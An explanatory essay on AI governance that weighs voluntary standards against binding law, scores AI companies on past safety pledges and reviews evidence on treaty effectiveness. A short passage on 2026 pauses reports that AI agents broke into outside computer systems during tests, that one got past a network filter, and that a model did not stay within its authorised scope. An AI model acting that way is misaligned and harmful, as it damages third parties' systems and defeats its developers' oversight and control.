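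Binding rules can be quick when a single government makes them. China regulated generative AI the year after ChatGPT appeared. California's governor vetoed one frontier AI bill in 2024, and the state enacted another in 2025. How long rules take seems to depend at least as much on how many parties must agree as on whether the rules are binding. The pacing problem is therefore a stronger argument against starting with a treaty than against starting with a national statute.

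Binding measures can also fail after years of work, and a government that waits for them may end up with neither a law nor a working standard. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) recounts how Canada's government announced an AI and data bill in 2021, which lapsed when Parliament was suspended. In the United States, President Trump revoked President Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025.

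Predictions about treaties deserve some caution too. In 2021 Johnson and Bowman thought a European framework convention on AI had become unlikely, but the Council of Europe opened one for signature three years later. They also expected any international agreement on AI to struggle to attract broad participation. The convention had only one ratification by October 2026, which is more consistent with that forecast.

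### What could three years of delay mean?

Slow policy instruments have to cope with rapid progress in AI. That progress is hard to express as a single number, but one common measure is the length of task that a model can complete half the time. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, estimates this length by how long a skilled person would need. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that it was doubling roughly every four months.

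The EU took about three years to turn its draft into the AI Act. If the length of tasks that the best AI models can complete doubles every four months, it doubles nine times in three years, a 512-fold increase. Models that could complete one-hour tasks at the start would be succeeded by models that could complete 512-hour tasks, or about three months of full-time work. At the same rate, task length would grow less than threefold in the six months before the Seoul commitments.

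The result depends heavily on the rate. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, compared with about seven months for 2019 to 2025. Over three years, the slower rate gives about a 35-fold increase and the faster one about a 5,000-fold increase. METR also warned in May 2026 that its current tasks cannot reliably measure anything above 16 hours, so 512 hours is an extrapolation far beyond the data.

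The measure also uses a 50% success rate, which is too low for much real work. METR's tasks are mostly software problems with clear scoring, and progress may be slower in jobs that involve other people or vague goals. A model that can do tasks 512 times as long is also not 512 times as dangerous. The calculation supports only the claim that the AI systems a law governs may be very different from those its drafters had in mind.

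The difficulty of updating binding rules matters more for some rules than for others. A ban on letting AI launch nuclear weapons would not need an update when models improve, but a computation threshold or a list of required tests probably would. Legislators can reduce the problem by putting the general duty in a statute and the technical detail in a document that is easier to revise, as the EU does with its code of practice. Voluntary rules also go out of date unless someone maintains them, and a company that can revise its promise quickly can also use that freedom to weaken it.

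### How does a standard gain force without a treaty?

A technical standard creates no legal duty by itself, but buyers, insurers, courts and legislators can make it costly to ignore.

Buyers can make voluntary standards binding on their suppliers through contracts. The Regulatory Review's *Procurement as an AI Governance Change Agent* (2022) describes soft-law standards as a way to promote responsible purchasing of AI. If a health ministry requires its suppliers to follow a testing standard, a supplier that skips the tests breaches its contract and may lose the sale. The ministry can set this requirement without other countries' agreement.

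An insurer can refuse to cover a company's legal liability unless the company follows a recognised guideline. Marchant thinks this could be a powerful incentive. He points to a similar one in stem cell research, where leading journals publish only scientists who show that they followed agreed research standards. Scientists need to publish, so they comply even though no statute requires it.

In negligence cases, American courts ask whether the defendant took reasonable care, and they often treat industry standards as evidence of what that means. In *Incentives or Obligations?*, an analysis for the Future of Privacy Forum, Fryc expects courts to use the AI Risk Management Framework in this way. The framework is a voluntary guide from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an American government agency. If an AI system injured someone, the victim's lawyer could ask why the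 developer had ignored the framework.

Following a standard is not a complete defence. Fryc cites one case in which a company met industry standards but failed to warn people about a remaining risk it knew of, and another in which a manufacturer resisted safer designs to save money. Compliance did not prove good faith in either case. Courts in most American states also consider industry standards when they decide whether a product is defective, but courts have not yet settled whether product liability law covers harm from AI.

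Legislatures can refer to a standard directly. NIST published its framework in January 2023, and several states have since passed laws that point to it or to outside standards in general:

- Texas gives companies a legal defence if they comply with the NIST framework or another recognised one.
- California requires frontier developers to disclose whether and how far they use national standards, international standards and industry best practice. New York has a similar rule.
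- Montana requires organisations that use AI in critical infrastructure to have a risk management framework that takes outside standards into account.
- Colorado's 2024 AI Act originally required some companies to follow a recognised framework and also offered them a defence for doing so. A later proposal to revise the Act dropped these references.

The same document can therefore be binding in one state, a legal defence in another and a subject for disclosure in a third. Some writers would strengthen the defence. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposes that government-authorised private bodies certify developers who volunteer, and that these developers gain protection from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of the models. *Private Standards as Liability Shields*, an article in a University of Minnesota law journal, proposes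 that American states use private standards in a similar way.

This gives companies a strong reason to join, but it also makes a bad standard more harmful, because victims may lose a claim they would otherwise have had. According to a review on the legal site Jotwell that discusses Marchant's work on self-driving cars, full immunity would leave large manufacturers that helped write the standards with too little reason to avoid harm. Marchant would not go as far as full immunity, and would give standards only partial weight on either side of a lawsuit.

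International trade rules can also give standards force. The World Trade Organization's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade requires governments to base their technical regulations on relevant international standards, unless these would be ineffective or inappropriate for a legitimate aim. A country that writes its own rule for AI in medical devices may have to explain why it did not use the international standard. The agreement covers goods, so it is much less clear whether it applies to an AI model that people use as an online service.

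Most of these methods need no new treaty, but they do rely on existing law, since purchasers need contract law and victims need courts. They work best on companies that sell products, want insurance or could be sued. They put little pressure on a military programme, or on a developer that trains a dangerous model for its own use and has no business in the countries where the standard matters. Those are some of the cases that most worry people who want a binding agreement.

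### Does soft law lead to hard law or replace it?

Many supporters of soft law expect it to prepare the way for binding rules. Governments can try out a commitment before they accept it as law, learn what works and narrow their disagreements. Shaffer and Pollack find this view across several schools of legal thought. They cite Abbott and Snidal, who describe three routes: states can add detail to a vague treaty, expand an agreement that began with a few members, or turn a non-binding instrument into a binding one.

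Human rights law followed the last of these routes, and Wallach and colleagues cite the Universal Declaration as a precursor of treaties. The declaration dates from 1948, but the binding covenants date from 1966 and took effect only in 1976. Soft law clearly hardened in this case, but 28 years is too slow to reassure someone who expects dangerous AI systems within a decade. Domestic legislation can be much quicker. Colorado and Texas wrote the NIST framework into statutes within about two years.

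Nanotechnology is a less encouraging case, because its standards spread without leading to a treaty. An international standards committee formed in 2005 had published 95 standards by November 2021. Johnson and Bowman call such standards the most significant tool for filling gaps in nanotechnology governance and find that the standards influenced national policy. Yet proposals for a framework convention came to little, and binding rules appeared only in the EU and New Zealand for very specific uses.

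Critics fear that voluntary schemes make binding rules less likely because they relieve the pressure on legislators. Marchant thinks private standards for self-driving cars have a chance of working because companies want to keep governments from imposing costlier regulations. If so, companies follow the standards partly to prevent a law, and have less reason to follow them once legislators lose interest.

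American privacy law may be an example. Thierer describes a large profession of corporate privacy officers, whose main association had more than 50,000 trained members by 2019. Congress had still not passed a general privacy law by 2022, despite at least a dozen years of major efforts. Thierer thinks soft law filled this gap, but a critic could reply that it made the gap easier to tolerate. The two explanations are hard to separate, because Congress often fails to pass technology bills for other reasons. Thierer partly blames opposition from unions and trial lawyers for the failure of self-driving car bills.

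Shaffer and Pollack think the stepping-stone argument leaves out deliberate conflict. Hard and soft law can be alternatives when states choose whichever suits the problem, or complements when one builds on the other. They can also be antagonists when a government that dislikes an existing rule promotes a new one to undermine it.

Soft law does not always support hard law, as a case from international security shows. The UN Charter generally forbids states to use force unless they act in self-defence or the Security Council authorises it. From the early 2000s, governments and campaigners promoted the "responsibility to protect", a political doctrine that calls on states to prevent mass atrocities. Shaffer and Pollack (2011) found that states and others had used soft-law statements on humanitarian intervention to undermine long-standing binding rules, and that this made the law less clear.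 The main fear in AI governance is different: that soft law will delay new binding rules, rather than weaken existing ones.

Shaffer and Pollack expect soft and hard law to work together when powerful states agree on what they want, and to conflict when those states disagree about who should bear the burden. They criticise international lawyers for relying too much on the prisoner's dilemma, which leaves out such disagreement.

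Suppose two powers each have their own safety test for AI models, and each power's payoff is 3 if both adopt its test, 2 if both adopt the other's, and 0 if they use different tests. Once both have adopted the same test, neither gains by switching alone, because its payoff would drop to 0. They need no inspectors or sanctions to keep the agreement, so a technical standard is enough. A standard would not be enough in the prisoner's dilemma, where each state gains by racing alone.

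Choosing the test is difficult in this second game because each power wants its own. The dispute becomes more serious when the choice has legal consequences. Shaffer and Pollack use the quarrel between the United States and the EU over genetically modified food to illustrate how governments use competing rules against each other. When a soft-law body becomes linked to binding rules, its members tend to bargain harder and share less information. If courts, trade rules and statutes give an AI standard more force, governments and companies have more reason to fight over its text, and agreement may take longer.

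### Would fast rules written by industry be weak?

Standards bodies can work quickly partly because the people from industry who take part already understand the technology, but those people also have an interest in the outcome. Mueller and Yoo acknowledge that a large company may push for a standard that raises its smaller rivals' costs, or for one that suits the industry better than the public. Less technical participants may not notice. Wider membership could help, though the choice of members affects the legitimacy of these bodies as well as the quality of their work.

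Mueller and Yoo reply that companies influence governments too. They cite a study of the American environmental regulator in which industry groups had 170 times as many informal contacts with the agency as public-interest groups did. The law professor Tracy Pearl similarly lists regulatory capture among six obstacles to regulating AI in the United States, but she also names industry dominance as a drawback of soft law, so capture alone does not show which approach is better.

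Another reply is that no single group can easily control a standard, because chip makers, cloud providers, model developers and firms that build applications want different things. This is plausible for a common reporting format or a method for testing bias, but less convincing for a rule that would stop large training runs, because chip makers, cloud providers and model developers would all lose business.

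Marchant says guidelines work best when every company has a reason to follow them, such as making its products compatible with other companies' products. He says companies are harder to persuade when a guideline reduces their profits, as one against using AI to manipulate people would. Gutierrez calls this dependence on incentives the most cited weakness of soft law. Voluntary standards are therefore most promising for shared definitions, test methods and incident reports, and least promising for limits that would make a developer delay or abandon a profitable model.

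Some proposals try to keep private expertise while giving the public more control. In *Regulatory Markets*, Hadfield and Clark (2026) warn of a "democratic deficit" when industry makes choices about values through technical standards. Under their approach, governments would set the outcomes they want and license private regulators, which would compete to achieve them. Ball's certification scheme also puts private bodies under government oversight. Either plan would need legislation to let a government license private regulators or protect certified developers from lawsuits.

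## Do AI companies keep their voluntary commitments?

Without such legislation, the limits on developers of advanced AI are often voluntary promises. Companies have a mixed record of keeping them. Researchers found public evidence that companies did about half of what they promised the White House in 2023, and one leading developer withdrew its best-known pledge in 2026. But that same year, two companies stopped some of their most valuable work even though no law required it.

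### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden administration. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. They promised to:

- test their models by attacking them, which developers call red-teaming, and share information about risks with governments and each other
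- protect unreleased model weights, the learned numbers that anyone would need to run a model, and reward outsiders who find security flaws
- help people recognise AI-generated content, and report publicly on what their models can and cannot do
- study risks to society, and support the use of AI on problems such as climate change and cancer

The companies said they intended to keep these commitments until regulations on the same issues came into force.

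In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) compared the promises with what 16 companies had published by the end of 2024. Because the commitments did not specify what would count as keeping them, the researchers turned each of 30 passages from the text into a yes-or-no indicator. The commitment on risks to society, for example, became four indicators, including whether the company advances AI safety research and whether it takes steps to protect children. A company scored one if its own published material showed that it had done what the passage describes, and zero if the researchers found no such evidence.

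The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of the 30 indicators (83%), and Apple lowest, with 4 (13%). The top six were the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon. Companies that signed earlier also tended to do better. Apple signed only about five months before the researchers' cut-off date, which may explain part of its low score.

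Companies did worst on securing model weights, with an average score of 17%. The researchers judged 16 companies on three indicators for this commitment, and only about eight of the 48 judgements were positive. Eleven companies scored zero, including Meta, Nvidia, IBM and Cohere. Some of these zeros are less worrying because several signatories mostly do not develop models and have few weights to protect.

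These scores measure what companies disclose, which can make their conduct look better or worse than it is. Only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything. A company that guarded its weights well but kept the details secret to avoid helping thieves would score zero. The researchers also excluded leaks, news reports and outside analysis, so a company could score one by publishing a reassuring account of a practice it followed poorly. They thought this was fair because each company could improve its score by publishing more.

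The scores also can't show whether the pledge changed what companies did. A large developer would probably have tested its models and hired safety researchers anyway, since its customers want products that work. Estimating the pledge's effect would require comparing signatories with their own behavior before they signed or with similar companies that didn't sign, but Wang and colleagues scored only signatories, and only once. The pledge added three percentage points if these companies would have met 50% of the indicators without it, but 33 if they would have met 20%.

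Wang and colleagues found three faults in the commitments' design. The wording was often vague, companies with very different businesses made the same promises, and nobody set up a way to monitor them. The scope was also unsettled. In July 2023 the promises covered only models more powerful than any then available, so a new model that matched OpenAI's GPT-4 fell outside them. By September the White House had changed the scope to models more powerful than the signatory's own best.

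### What do safety frameworks promise?

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, companies promised to publish frontier safety frameworks, which explain how they will assess and limit severe risks from their models. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assessed how much the 12 published frameworks committed companies to do, but not whether companies followed them.

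The researchers worked at SaferAI, an organisation that assesses how AI companies manage risk. They used 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the Canadian developer Cohere scored lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%.

| Part of the framework | Median score | Score from combining the best practices of all 12 companies |
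|---|---|---|
| Governance: who decides and who checks | 20% | 75% |
| Treatment: what the company will do to reduce risk | 21% | 54% |
| Identification: how it finds risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysis: how it measures risk and sets limits | 17% | 39% |

A company that adopted its peers' best practice on every criterion would score 54% overall, three times the median. This makes it harder for companies to argue that stronger promises are impractical, because at least one competitor has already made each of them.

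A score of 18% does not mean that a company broke 82% of its promises. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that low scores may be natural when a field this young is compared with industries that have had decades of practice. One of the researchers, Siméon Campos, had also helped develop the benchmark, and other experts might weight the criteria differently. The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index covers more of what companies do, with 33 indicators in six areas, but examines the frameworks in less detail.

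The findings about wording depend less on the choice of benchmark. Stelling and colleagues think a framework should pair a measurable sign of danger with a measurable safeguard. A hypothetical commitment might read, "If our model doubles the success rate of amateurs at a dangerous laboratory task, we will pause deployment until our filters block 99% of such requests." An outsider with the test results could tell whether the company had kept this promise. Most actual frameworks use phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major decisions such as pausing development. A company that considers a pause and rejects it has kept its word, so critics have almost nothing to hold it to.

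All 12 companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. Several measure risk relative to their competitors, which could let standards fall across the industry without any company breaking a promise. If one company releases a riskier model, another can say that its own equally risky model adds little danger.

The frameworks also provide few internal checks. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on the involvement of internal auditors, and the median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was zero. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies weakened their commitments when revising their frameworks. Without a record of changes and the reasons for them, outsiders can't easily tell whether a company has learned something or is lowering its standards.

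### One pledge dropped, several pauses chosen

Anthropic, whose Responsible Scaling Policy had been the highest-scoring framework, made the most prominent change. Version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

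The company's reason was that if it stopped alone, its rivals might build the same dangerous system with fewer precautions, as in the prisoner's dilemma between states. The revised policy relies more on safety roadmaps and risk reports, which may help outsiders learn more about the danger but don't stop the company from going ahead.

One can defend the revision as honest, since a conditional promise that a company will keep is worth more than an absolute one that it won't. But if two companies are level and each will pause only when it has a significant lead, neither will pause, and both could continue with inadequate safeguards while complying with their policies. A promise to pause if the other company does would avoid this, provided that each could check what the other was doing.

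Six months later, both Anthropic and OpenAI did stop some of their work. They acted after AI agents had broken into outside computer systems during tests:

- OpenAI paused part of its reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks. It also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026).
- Anthropic halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026).
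- In September, after an agent in training got past a network filter, OpenAI said it would pause all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, the Press Trust of India reported.
- OpenAI then shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

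These pauses are good evidence that companies will sometimes make real sacrifices that the law doesn't require. They are weaker evidence that written promises hold, because Anthropic paused some of its work after dropping its pledge. The companies also had strong self-interested reasons to stop. A developer whose agents break into other firms' computers can face lawsuits, official investigations and lost customers, so carrying on was less attractive than it would normally be in a race. Companies have less incentive to stop when the harm would fall mainly on strangers or appear only years later.

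The companies also decided what to pause and for how long. OpenAI began rolling out its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September, six days after its hold on the largest training run ended. After the September incident, OpenAI said it would resume training once it was confident it had additional safeguards. OpenAI therefore decides when to resume, and it loses money for as long as the pause lasts.

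### Are the two newest pledges better designed?

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Crowell & Moring, describes it as a one-page voluntary agreement. Trump called its standards "morally binding", according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*.

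Republic World's *'Morally Binding' But Voluntary* quotes the accord's four layers of control. Each company will monitor its models for dangerous capabilities and unauthorised access to computer systems. An internal team will check that these controls work, an external auditor will assess them independently, and an independent committee of the board will receive the reports and see that the company fixes any problems. The signatories accept that it may make sense to turn these steps into law over time.

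The accord improves on the 2023 commitments by giving named people the job of monitoring. Stelling and colleagues found that few frameworks provided for internal audit, a gap the accord would also fill. It is fairly precise about these structures, and an outsider could find out whether a company has hired an auditor. But it sets no limit on how dangerous a model may be. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord does not establish a common auditor or a single testing method, so two auditors could test for the same risk in ways that make their results impossible to compare.

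Two of the older faults remain. Nvidia accepts the same four layers as OpenAI, although it mainly sells chips. And the auditor reports to the company's own board, and none of the four layers requires anyone to publish the findings, so the public could learn that an audit took place without learning the results.

Administration officials met the companies on 3 December to follow up and set dates, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for implementing its controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards, and it "will aim" to have its board committee review compliance by the same day. The auditors may start before the standards exist, and a board could be reviewing compliance with rules the company adopted that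 week. Still, the 2023 commitments had no comparable schedule.

Both governments and companies endorsed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which President Macron announced on 9 November 2026. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) listed six governments and ten companies that day. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published the next day, lists nine of each. It adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, but leaves out the developer Sakana AI. SaferAI, which had criticised vague promises, also endorsed the text.

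Some of its commitments are stronger than others. Developers commit without qualification to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks. They also commit to have mechanisms for shutting down models within their control, including during training and internal use. They promise much less on outside evaluation, which they will support only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and only as appropriate and consistent with their existing arrangements. A company that currently allows little outside testing could continue as before and still say it had kept its commitment.

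On serious incidents, the signatories only "recognize the value" of better reporting and of exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help. They do promise to comply strictly with safety standards that national authorities have established or recognised, but this commitment requires nothing in countries without such standards.

The Paris text goes further on publication than the American accord. Signatories agree to publish the non-sensitive results of evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository. If they do, outsiders could compare companies without relying on what each chose to disclose. That reliance was the main difficulty for Wang and colleagues. The text gives no date for either step, and Libnanews (2026) noted that the French announcement included no timetable or sanctions.

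Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that the French Center for AI Safety, one of the groups behind the red-lines campaign, thought the declaration lacked enforcement power. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, supports everything in it but told Global News that it will never work without regulators to follow it up (*Canada joins AI safety declaration but without 'teeth,' what can it do?*). He is right that nothing in the text compels a signatory to act, but "never" goes further than the evidence, since companies have kept some promises without a regulator, especially when they had their own reasons to.

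| Pledge | Precision | Monitoring | Sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House, 2023 | Often vague; no test of completion | None | None |
| Seoul, 2024 | Each company writes its own framework, usually with wide discretion | Outsiders can read the frameworks | None in the pledge itself |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Names four layers of control; no risk limits or common tests | Auditors and board committees; a meeting with officials in December | None |
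| Paris Call, November 2026 | Clear on disclosure and shutdown; hedged on outside evaluation | Standard reporting and a public repository, with no date | None |

### When does a voluntary commitment hold?

A company has a reason to keep a promise if the benefit of the promised action, plus the expected penalty for breaking its word, outweighs the burden of keeping it. The expected penalty works as it does for a treaty, except that it comes from customers, investors, employees or officials who think less of the company.

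Suppose keeping a promise costs a company $2 million and brings it a benefit of $1 million, and the company would lose $10 million if outsiders caught it breaking the promise. With a 5% chance of being caught, the benefit plus the expected penalty is $1.5 million, which is less than the cost, so the company is better off breaking the promise. With a 20% chance, the total is $3 million, and the company is better off keeping it. If a close rival makes delay more expensive and the cost rises to $6 million, the company has a reason to keep the promise only if the chance of being caught is above 50%. These numbers are invented, but the example helps explain why companies might keep some promises and drop others.

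Detecting a broken commitment depends on its wording as well as on inspection. Nobody can show that a company broke a promise to "consider" a pause, and outsiders can rarely see how well a company guards its model weights. The promised audits and the Paris repository could make detection more likely, but only if the people who see the results can act on them. Stelling and colleagues cite research suggesting that companies often respond to public ratings, particularly when their reputation affects hiring or relations with regulators. A law that penalises a company for breaking its own framework would directly increase what the company loses by doing so.

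A company far ahead of its rivals can absorb a month's delay, while one that is level with them may lose its position. Pledges to pause are therefore least reliable in a close race, which is also when developers are most tempted to skimp on safety. It would help if the main competitors made the same promise and could check that the others were keeping it, but the 2026 pledges fall well short of this. Only OpenAI and Anthropic signed both the White House accord and the Paris text. Google and Meta signed only the accord, Microsoft only the Paris text, and no Chinese developer signed either.

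Companies can also avoid breaking a promise by rewriting it first. A commitment is more dependable if the company has to announce changes in advance, explain them and keep the old version available, because customers and officials can object before a weaker version takes effect.

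## Do treaties change what states do?

A ratified treaty is harder to change than a company's safety policy because no government can rewrite it alone. But a government can still break the treaty, leave it, or sign only treaties that require what it already meant to do. The case for putting binding rules first therefore depends partly on how much treaties have changed what states do. Outside trade and finance, the best evidence is discouraging, but little of it concerns arms control, the field that an agreement to restrain advanced AI would most resemble.

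### The largest review

*International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022) combined decades of statistical research on treaties, using methods from medicine and public health. Steven Hoffman writes in Democracy Without Borders that his team searched 11 databases, went through 24,096 records and found 224 studies that measured a treaty's effects in numbers. Only about 82 gave enough detail for a meta-analysis, which pools the results of separate studies, his co-author Mathieu Poirier told Nautilus. The team analysed 53 of the more than 250,000 treaties in existence.

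To compare results on tariffs with results on torture, the researchers converted each one into a Z-statistic, which is the estimated effect divided by its standard error (a measure of the estimate's uncertainty). If a study finds that a treaty cut child labour by 2 percentage points, with a standard error of 1, its Z-statistic is 2. A study with four times as much data might find the same cut with a standard error of 0.5, giving a Z-statistic of 4. The pooled figures therefore reflect how clearly researchers detected an effect and are a poor guide to its size.

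Only trade and finance treaties had measurable intended effects. The counts of enforcement mechanisms below come from Down To Earth's *More harm than good*.

| Policy area | Measurable intended effect | Treaties with an enforcement mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| Trade and finance | Yes | 9 of 20 |
| Environment | No | 2 of 5 |
| Human rights, humanitarian, maritime and security | No, in any of the four | 0 of 28 |

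A failure to find an effect does not prove that there was none. The title of the policymaker summary *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* goes further than its text, where Poirier and Hoffman say that many of these treaties either failed or lacked rigorous study. They also report some harmful associations. The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child had the worst results, including more child labour, while the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade was associated with less child labour, although its purpose was to reduce trade barriers.

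The researchers tested four features that negotiators can include in a treaty: transparency (sharing information), oversight (monitoring the parties), complaint procedures, and enforcement, such as financial penalties or expulsion. Outside trade and finance, only enforcement showed potential to make treaties more effective. According to the team's published protocol, *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, the comparison of enforcement mechanisms was planned before the team saw the results. This makes it less likely that the researchers tried many comparisons and reported only the one that worked.

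But the table shows little evidence for this finding. Only two of the 33 treaties outside trade and finance had an enforcement mechanism, and both were environmental. If those two happened to deal with easier problems, enforcement would look effective even if it did nothing. Two treaties are too few to support Poirier and Hoffman's general conclusion that, without enforcement, future treaties outside trade and finance are "unlikely to be worth their considerable effort".

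The review counts arms control as part of security, which together with three other areas accounts for 28 treaties. None of the 28 had an enforcement mechanism, so the review includes no arms control treaty with penalties. It therefore can't show whether the inspections and sanctions proposed for an AI agreement would work.

Two other findings complicate the case for binding law. Treaties negotiated in large forums tended to have less effect, perhaps because negotiators weaken a text until everyone accepts it. Studies also found larger effects when they measured from signature rather than from ratification or entry into force. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that negotiating and signing change what governments regard as normal, and that this may matter more than the legal duty that follows. If they are right, a political declaration might have some of the same effect. Another explanation is that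 governments sign when they have already decided to change course, so signing does not cause the change.

### Would the states have done it anyway?

That second explanation is an example of selection, the main difficulty in judging any treaty's effect. Suppose ten states consider banning a weapon. Six have no use for it and join, while four want it and stay out. A researcher comparing the two groups would find that no member had the weapon and every non-member did, even though the treaty had not changed what any state did.

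Some scholars believe this is roughly what happened with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, under which most states gave up the right to nuclear weapons. *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, sets out their argument that states joined because they had little intention of building a bomb, so the treaty screened its members without constraining them. CSIS doubts that anyone will settle the question for certain.

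Selection can also make a treaty look less effective than it is. A government with a poor human rights record may sign a treaty to win aid or avoid criticism, and its later abuses count against the treaty. Almost every state has ratified the Convention on the Rights of the Child, so there are few non-members to compare with its members.

Even without selection, researchers may mistake two unrelated trends for the effect of a treaty if they ignore how slowly the data change. Chilton and Posner (2018), in *Treaties and Human Rights*, point out that both ratifications and measures of repression change little from year to year. Thirty years of figures from one country therefore contain much less information than thirty separate cases would.

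The other major difficulty is that treaties often require little of states. Raustiala (2010) observes in *Information and International Agreements* that governments join cautiously and often negotiate texts that mostly preserve the status quo. *Is the Good News About Compliance Good News About Cooperation?* (George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom, 1996) focuses on this problem and defines a treaty's depth as how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. States can have excellent compliance with a shallow treaty because none of them gains much by breaking it.

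Deeper treaties need stronger enforcement for the same reason. In the model of the AI race above, a state gained 1 by racing while its rival held back, so an expected penalty just over 1 would restrain it. If a treaty required the state to give up an advantage worth 3, the expected penalty would have to exceed 3. States' good compliance with the many modest treaties that have no penalties is therefore weak evidence that they would obey a ban on building superintelligence.

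Poor compliance can be equally misleading. *How Compliance Understates Effectiveness* (2014) argues that a rule can change a state's behaviour even when the state does not fully comply. A country that promises to cut pollution by 30% and manages 20% has broken its promise, but it has still cut pollution more than if it had promised 5% and met that target.

### The case for slower effects

Some scholars think this focus on punishment rests on a mistaken view of why states break treaties. In *The New Sovereignty* (1995), Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes attribute most breaches to ambiguous wording, lack of money or expertise, and the time needed to make the required changes. They recommend reporting, technical help and persistent questioning rather than sanctions, which states rarely use and find expensive. Downs and colleagues reply that this approach works mainly for shallow treaties.

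In *Mobilizing for Human Rights* (2009), Beth Simmons argues that treaties work through domestic politics, because ratification puts an issue on the national agenda, gives lawyers something to cite in court and helps campaigners organise. She expects ratification to matter most in countries that are neither stable democracies nor firm dictatorships, because people there have both a reason to demand rights and some chance of winning them.

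Simmons used instrumental variables to separate the effect of ratification from a government's prior intentions. This method relies on factors that influence ratification but do not affect the outcome in any other way. *Effects of the Convention on the Rights of the Child*, a later study of child health, reports that she found a weak beneficial effect on measles vaccination but none on vaccination against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough. These findings modestly support her theory and are more favourable to the convention than the alarming result on child labour.

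Tobacco control is a clearer example of law working through domestic and international courts. When Philip Morris brought an arbitration case against Uruguay over its cigarette packaging rules, the World Health Organization's (WHO's) tobacco convention was very important to the defence, according to *The WHO FCTC's lessons for addressing the commercial determinants of health*. Uruguay won in 2016. The convention helped a willing government defend strict rules against a large company, although it did not force Uruguay to adopt them. A binding AI convention might similarly help a small country that regulated a foreign developer.

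These domestic routes need courts and campaigners who can see what the government is doing, so they are much less promising for a secret military AI programme. But an AI treaty would have an advantage that human rights treaties lack. *Experimentally Testing the Effectiveness of Human Rights Treaties* explains that reciprocity drives compliance in most areas of international law, because if one state breaks a commitment, the other can respond in kind. No government can usefully answer torture abroad by torturing its own citizens, but a state whose rival resumed a banned training run could resume its own. The poor record of human rights treaties is therefore a doubtful guide to how an agreement between AI powers would fare.

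### Does legal form make the difference?

Comparing a treaty with no treaty doesn't show whether a non-binding agreement would have worked as well. Research on environmental agreements is more helpful, because governments have often used both binding and non-binding agreements for the same problem. In *Form and Substance in International Agreements* (2005), Kal Raustiala distinguishes an agreement's legal form (whether it is binding) from its substance (how much change it requires) and its structure (how the parties monitor and review performance). He finds that governments often accept binding agreements only if they require little change or have weak review.

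Europe's effort to reduce nitrogen oxides, which contribute to acid rain, shows the trade-off. In the Sofia Protocol of 1988, governments made a binding commitment to hold emissions at 1987 levels by 1994. At the same time, twelve of them signed a political declaration promising cuts of about 30% by 1998. Several missed that target. *The Implementation and Effectiveness of International Environmental Commitments* (1998), edited by Victor, Raustiala and Skolnikoff, concludes from cases like this that non-binding commitments can influence governments more than binding ones, because governments unsure whether they can deliver will promise more when failing would not break the law.

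Down To Earth lists the Sofia Protocol among the treaties that performed worse than trade agreements in the meta-analysis. The protocol required only a freeze on emissions, so its weak result may reflect its modest requirements more than any general weakness of binding law.

Efforts to reduce pollution in the North Sea followed a similar course. Binding conventions from the 1970s had produced slow progress. In 1987 ministers from eight countries made a non-binding promise to halve, by 1995, the amounts of nutrients and certain dangerous substances reaching the sea. The countries largely met the target for phosphorus but missed it for nitrogen, much of which comes from farms. In a 2006 article, *Soft Law, Hard Law, and Effective Implementation of International Environmental Norms*, Jon Birger Skjærseth, Olav Schram Stokke and Jørgen Wettestad studied this case along with European air pollution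 and fishing subsidies. They found that soft law helped governments agree on ambitious aims, while hard law helped them carry out those aims. EU directives later made some of the North Sea promises binding.

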